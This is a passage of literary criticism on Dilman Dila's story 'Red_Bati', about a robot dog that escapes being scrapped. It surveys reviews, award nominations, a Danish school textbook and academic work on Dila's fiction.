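Dila joins machines and spirits most fully in *The Blossoming of the Big Tree*. SFWA lists it as a July 2026 novella from Ododo Press, Dila's own small press. Yat Madit returns as the political system of a union of self-governing villages. The central character, Adita, is a seventy-year-old recluse who has to coordinate the villages' defence when a superpower attacks. According to the publisher's summary on NetGalley, the invader wants to steal the technology behind their way of life.

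Some of that technology contains living jok code. *Jok* is the Acholi word for a spirit or spiritual power, and Cole (2026), in *No One at the Centre*, describes the code as sentient programming rooted in Acholi spiritual tradition. Cole likes the book but complains that Dila never fully explains the mechanisms the ending depends on. That makes it hard to tell whether the code contains a spirit, is one, or just behaves like one. Still, the hologram's choice between code and spirit would make little sense to anyone who used jok code.

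"Red_Bati" may be closer to this idea than its English suggests. Dila told Vector that the characters in most of his stories aren't speaking English, and that he sometimes struggles to convey exactly what they say. He doesn't specify which language Granny spoke with her robot dog. If it was Acholi, the word behind "spirit" could be *jok*, a power that can live in code and might not require anyone to be born.

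## How reviewers, prize voters, teachers and scholars have read it

Most reviewers discussed "Red_Bati" in a paragraph of an anthology review. Nearly all of them liked it. They disagree mainly about whether the robot's escape is clever or far-fetched.

### The reviews

In a review devoted to the story, Uckelman describes a constant tension between seeing Red_Bati as a collection of mechanical parts and seeing him as somebody. She concludes that people must keep asking to whom and to what they ascribe humanity, and why. She leaves the question open for Red_Bati and notes that his plan doesn't depend on the answer.

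The reviewers' pronouns are a small test of her question. Uckelman calls Red_Bati "he" and Silverwolf calls him "it". Anifowoshe Ibrahim, in *Review of Dominion*, begins with "it" and changes to "him" in the sentence where Granny's ghost appears. John Folk-Williams, in SciFi Mind's *The Year's Best African Speculative Fiction*, writes that "its owner" died, then calls Granny "the one person who took him seriously". People are just as inconsistent about real dogs, so this doesn't prove much, but both reviews switch to "him" when they present Granny as the robot's companion.

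Ibrahim thinks the story forces readers to question their beliefs, and that people find their place in the world by doing so. He doesn't say which beliefs he means, but he quotes the argument about spirits. His quotation stops when Red_Bati says that he is aware of himself and omits the hologram's reply that awareness isn't enough, so someone who knew the story only from this review would think that Red_Bati had the last word.

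Some reviewers make the danger to Red_Bati more deliberate than it is in the story. Ibrahim describes him as escaping the scrapheap, and Folk-Williams writes that the ship is taking him "to his destruction". The blogger at Runalong the Shelves describes "sentient robots fighting to stay alive after being judged as defective", although Red_Bati is alone when the story opens. In these summaries his owners want him dead, which makes the hijacking easier to excuse than it is in Dila's version.

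Folk-Williams discusses "Red_Bati" right after Tobias Buckell's "Scar Tissue", another story about a robot and its place among people. In Buckell's story, nobody can program anything as complex as a human being, so the robot starts out like a raging baby and a foster father has to raise it. Red_Bati plans to build robots that don't need an upbringing, so they would have nothing like his own ten years with Granny.

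The blogger at Runalong the Shelves counts the story among the favourites in *Dominion* and says that Dila conveys a lot about its world "without confusing the reader". The StoryGraph reader cathepsut found it a bit like "a physics lecture, with a side dish of techno-babble". Dila does keep stopping to explain things. Some explanations are necessary, such as the history of the dumbots, because the second basenji's silence would make no sense without it. But the story doesn't need the numbers of the shelves and cells. cathepsut also thought the ending was abrupt and wanted a novella, but gave the story four stars out of five.

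### Is the escape believable?

Folk-Williams calls the story "a tour de force of ingenuity and careful strategy" and classifies it as space piracy. Silverwolf admires Dila for writing a moving story without any living human characters, but she thinks the escape is the weak point because the plot requires abilities "far beyond what one would expect for such a machine". She doesn't say which abilities.

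If she means his intelligence, the story explains it with the Z-Kwa chip. Dila openly states the premise that one man could give his grandmother's robot pet a mind, though it may be hard to believe.

The theft of the other dog's identity is mostly credible. On real networks, a device can pass for another by copying its address, and the ship doesn't seem to require much more. Reading the numbers through the other dog's back is less likely, since X-rays go straight through most ink, so the numbers would have to be etched or printed in metal. Dila also never explains the laser. It isn't on his list of what Nyota Energy's technicians added to Red_Bati, though a mining robot might well carry one.

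The humans' oversights are harder to accept. The technicians gave Red_Bati a new BIOS, the software that starts a computer, but didn't notice a second processor or erase his recordings of Granny. The crew then shut him down for the rest of the voyage but left a charged battery inside him, and the plot depends on that mistake.

Dila at least sets up this carelessness by making Nyota Energy a company that cuts costs and assumes its dumbots will do nothing unexpected.

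Red_Bati's skin is rated to −400 °C, which is below absolute zero, but the plot works as long as the skin can withstand the storeroom while it has power. A limit of −260 °C would be enough. The storeroom's temperature of −250 °C is realistic for a fuel store because it is close to the boiling point of liquid hydrogen, which is used as rocket fuel.

The battery figures are also slightly inconsistent. With the hologram off, Red_Bati's 48% should last a little under nineteen hours. At that rate, the 35% he has left after hibernating should last more than thirteen hours, but Dila says ten. Dila may be allowing for the power Red_Bati will use once he starts moving.

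The story accounts for the floating ice, which looks like another error. Rust needs liquid water, so a speck of ice at −250 °C couldn't rust anything, and the hologram makes much the same point when she tells Red_Bati that it's "not even water".

The wrong figures don't affect the argument about whether Red_Bati is a person, because that argument depends on a chip being able to produce a mind, which Dila asks readers to take for granted. The technicians' oversight matters more because it affects how much they are to blame. They rebuilt the robot's body and replaced his software without looking inside his ribcage, so they are less innocent than if they had had no way of knowing.

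### Prizes

"Red_Bati" was one of six nominees for the British Science Fiction Association's award for the best short fiction of 2020, which covers works under 40,000 words. Members of the association and of Eastercon, the annual British science fiction convention, voted, and the prize went to Ida Keogh's "Infinite Tea in the Demara Cafe", according to Locus' *2020 BSFA Awards Winners* (2021). Another nominee, Ekpeki's "Ife-Iyoku, the Tale of Imadeyunuagbon", also came from *Dominion*. The anthology won a British Fantasy Award, according to File 770's *2021 British Fantasy Society Short Story Competition Winners* (2021).

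"Red_Bati" and Dila's "Yat Madit" were among the 51 short stories longlisted for the 2021 Nommo Awards, which the African Speculative Fiction Society gives for speculative fiction by Africans. The society has roughly 200 members. *The Longlist for the African Speculative Fiction Society's 2021 Nommo Awards* (2021) explains that each member may nominate up to five titles in a category. File 770's *2021 Nommo Nominations Longlist* (2021) notes that the list includes every nominated title, even those with a single nomination, so the story's place on it doesn't show that many members supported it.

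"Red_Bati" did not advance to the shortlist of five short stories given on the society's Nommo Awards page. Dila's *A Fledgling Abiba*, about an orphaned girl with magical powers, made the novella shortlist but lost to "Ife-Iyoku". Locus' *2021 Nommo Awards Winners* (2021) reports that Innocent Chizaram Ilo's "Rat and Finch Are Friends" and Tlotlo Tsamaase's "Behind Our Irises" tied for the short story prize.

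The Science Fiction Awards Database's page on Dilman Dila lists only one other nomination, for *Where Rivers Go to Die*, a finalist for the 2024 Philip K. Dick Award. "Red_Bati" is therefore his only individual story listed there. Voters don't give reasons, so the nominations show that people liked the story but not how they understood it.

### A Danish schoolbook

Jesper Kaalund's *The Future Is Written*, which Forlaget Columbus published in 2024, is for the last two years of Danish upper secondary school. In the preface, Kaalund says he concentrates on recent science fiction that has not been anthologized. Three anthologies had already printed "Red_Bati", so he may mean anthologies for Danish schools.

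Kaalund put "Red_Bati" in his chapter on artificial intelligence rather than the one on space, although the story is set on a spaceship. The AI chapter opens with Isaac Asimov's "Reason" (1941), in which a robot decides that humans are too feeble to have built it, takes control of its space station and runs it well. Red_Bati also takes control from humans, but he knows who gave him his mind, and he wants to count as human.

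The chapter also covers "Be Right Back" (2013), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a grieving woman talks to an imitation of her dead partner that a company has assembled from his messages and posts. Red_Bati similarly makes himself a hologram of Granny from his recordings of her. The comparison makes this seem less like a robot's peculiarity and more like something a lonely person might do.

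Before they read the story, pupils design a robot for elderly people. They decide what it should and perhaps shouldn't do, invent a name along the lines of "dumbot", and make an advertisement for it. They then discuss what will happen to the robot when its owner dies. The order is clever because pupils think like Akili and like a salesman before they meet the robot dog. The questions cover the needs the robot should meet, but not whether it might have needs of its own.

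While reading, pupils note what they learn about Red_Bati and how they learn it. They also list the technical terms and everything the humans have done to keep themselves safe. The list of terms suggests that Kaalund expected pupils to have some of the trouble cathepsut had. The list of safety measures would include the clamps, the camera and the ban on self-aware robots, none of which stops Red_Bati.

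The book's gloss of "agoraphobia" as a fear of open spaces and of leaving home is less helpful. Dila probably used the word by mistake for the robot's fear of water, so the gloss could lead pupils to look for a phobia that Red_Bati doesn't have.

In his introduction, Kaalund says that science fiction always seems to be about whether technology will liberate or enslave humankind. "Red_Bati" doesn't fit this description well, because the machine is the one in servitude.

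### Scholarship on Dila

Academics have written a fair amount about Dila but apparently nothing about "Red_Bati". Much of their work concerns his earlier collection, *A Killing in the Sun*.

*'Jujutech'* (Stier, 2019), a master's thesis at Rhodes University in South Africa, takes its title from a term that the scholar Ian MacDonald coined. Jujutech is a style of African science fiction that draws on both technology and juju, the practice of working with spirits and unseen powers. Stier argues that Dila mixes different kinds of knowledge and refuses to rank them. Dila's villains tend to be people who want absolute power, and they can come from either the technological or the juju side.

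Two of Stier's examples are close to "Red_Bati". In "The Doctor's Truck", an evil spirit seems to possess a truck that kills a girl, but a rival doctor has rigged it to run by remote control. In "The Healer", conversely, a rich farmer called Kasito appears to use robots instead of slaves, but he has kidnapped and killed people and used juju to reanimate their corpses and disguise them as robots.

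Jujutech doesn't fit "Red_Bati" very well. Red_Bati's mind comes from a chip, the hologram comes from recordings, and no spirit does anything in the storeroom. The characters argue about spirits, but the plot would work without them. The story counts as jujutech only if one gives a lot of weight to Red_Bati's doubt, late in the story, about whether it is all code.

Stier's point about absolute claims applies better to "Red_Bati". The hologram insists that only the natural-born have spirits, the kind of rigid rule Stier thinks Dila distrusts. Stier also argues that Kasito uses terrible means for a noble cause, stopping a religion that is destroying the natural world. Red_Bati also has a good cause and uses another body to get what he wants. He is much less guilty than Kasito because he kills no people to do it, but Stier's reading is a reason not to assume that Dila approves of everything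 his hero does.

*Dystopian Futures* (Nabutanyi 2022), an article in the *Journal of Literary Studies*, is about epidemics in three of Dila's stories. Only one of them, the mosquito story "The Leafy Man", is in *A Killing in the Sun*. Nabutanyi reads it as being about the causes of epidemics. In the story, a company ignores a local healer who is already bringing malaria under control, releases its modified mosquitoes, and then sprays an insecticide that turns them into something worse.

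"Red_Bati" has no epidemic, but a small version of this irony occurs when white-cell.sys uses scarce power on a harmless speck of ice. One could also call a robot who plans to build more of his kind an infection, but only from the mining company's point of view, and Dila tells the story from the robot's.

Nabutanyi also surveys earlier critics, including Timothy Sean Wright, who finds monstrosity in Dila's fiction where ecological catastrophe meets corporate neo-colonialism. Nyota Energy is as careless as the mosquito company, but it has a Swahili name and Dila doesn't present it as foreign. Wright's interest in corporations therefore fits "Red_Bati" better than his point about colonialism.

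The closest parallel to "Red_Bati" in Nabutanyi's article is "The Taking of Oleng" (2017). Its joyeyos are human minds "trapped" in plastic rat bodies, and Red_Bati thinks of himself as "a human trapped in a pet robot". The joyeyos abduct Oleng, a disabled man, because they hope to find a cure in his body. Oleng doubts that anyone will try hard to rescue him, since people regard him as vermin too.

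Nabutanyi argues that society in this story denies some people's humanity through the words it uses for them. Part of his evidence is that Dila writes "joyeyo" in lowercase, but this is weak evidence because "human" is lowercase too. The words "thing" and "vermin" support his argument much better, and it applies easily to a captain who tags a worker DISABLED and puts him in a freezer. None of the reviewers reads "Red_Bati" as a story about disability, although its hero is in the freezer because he lost a forearm.
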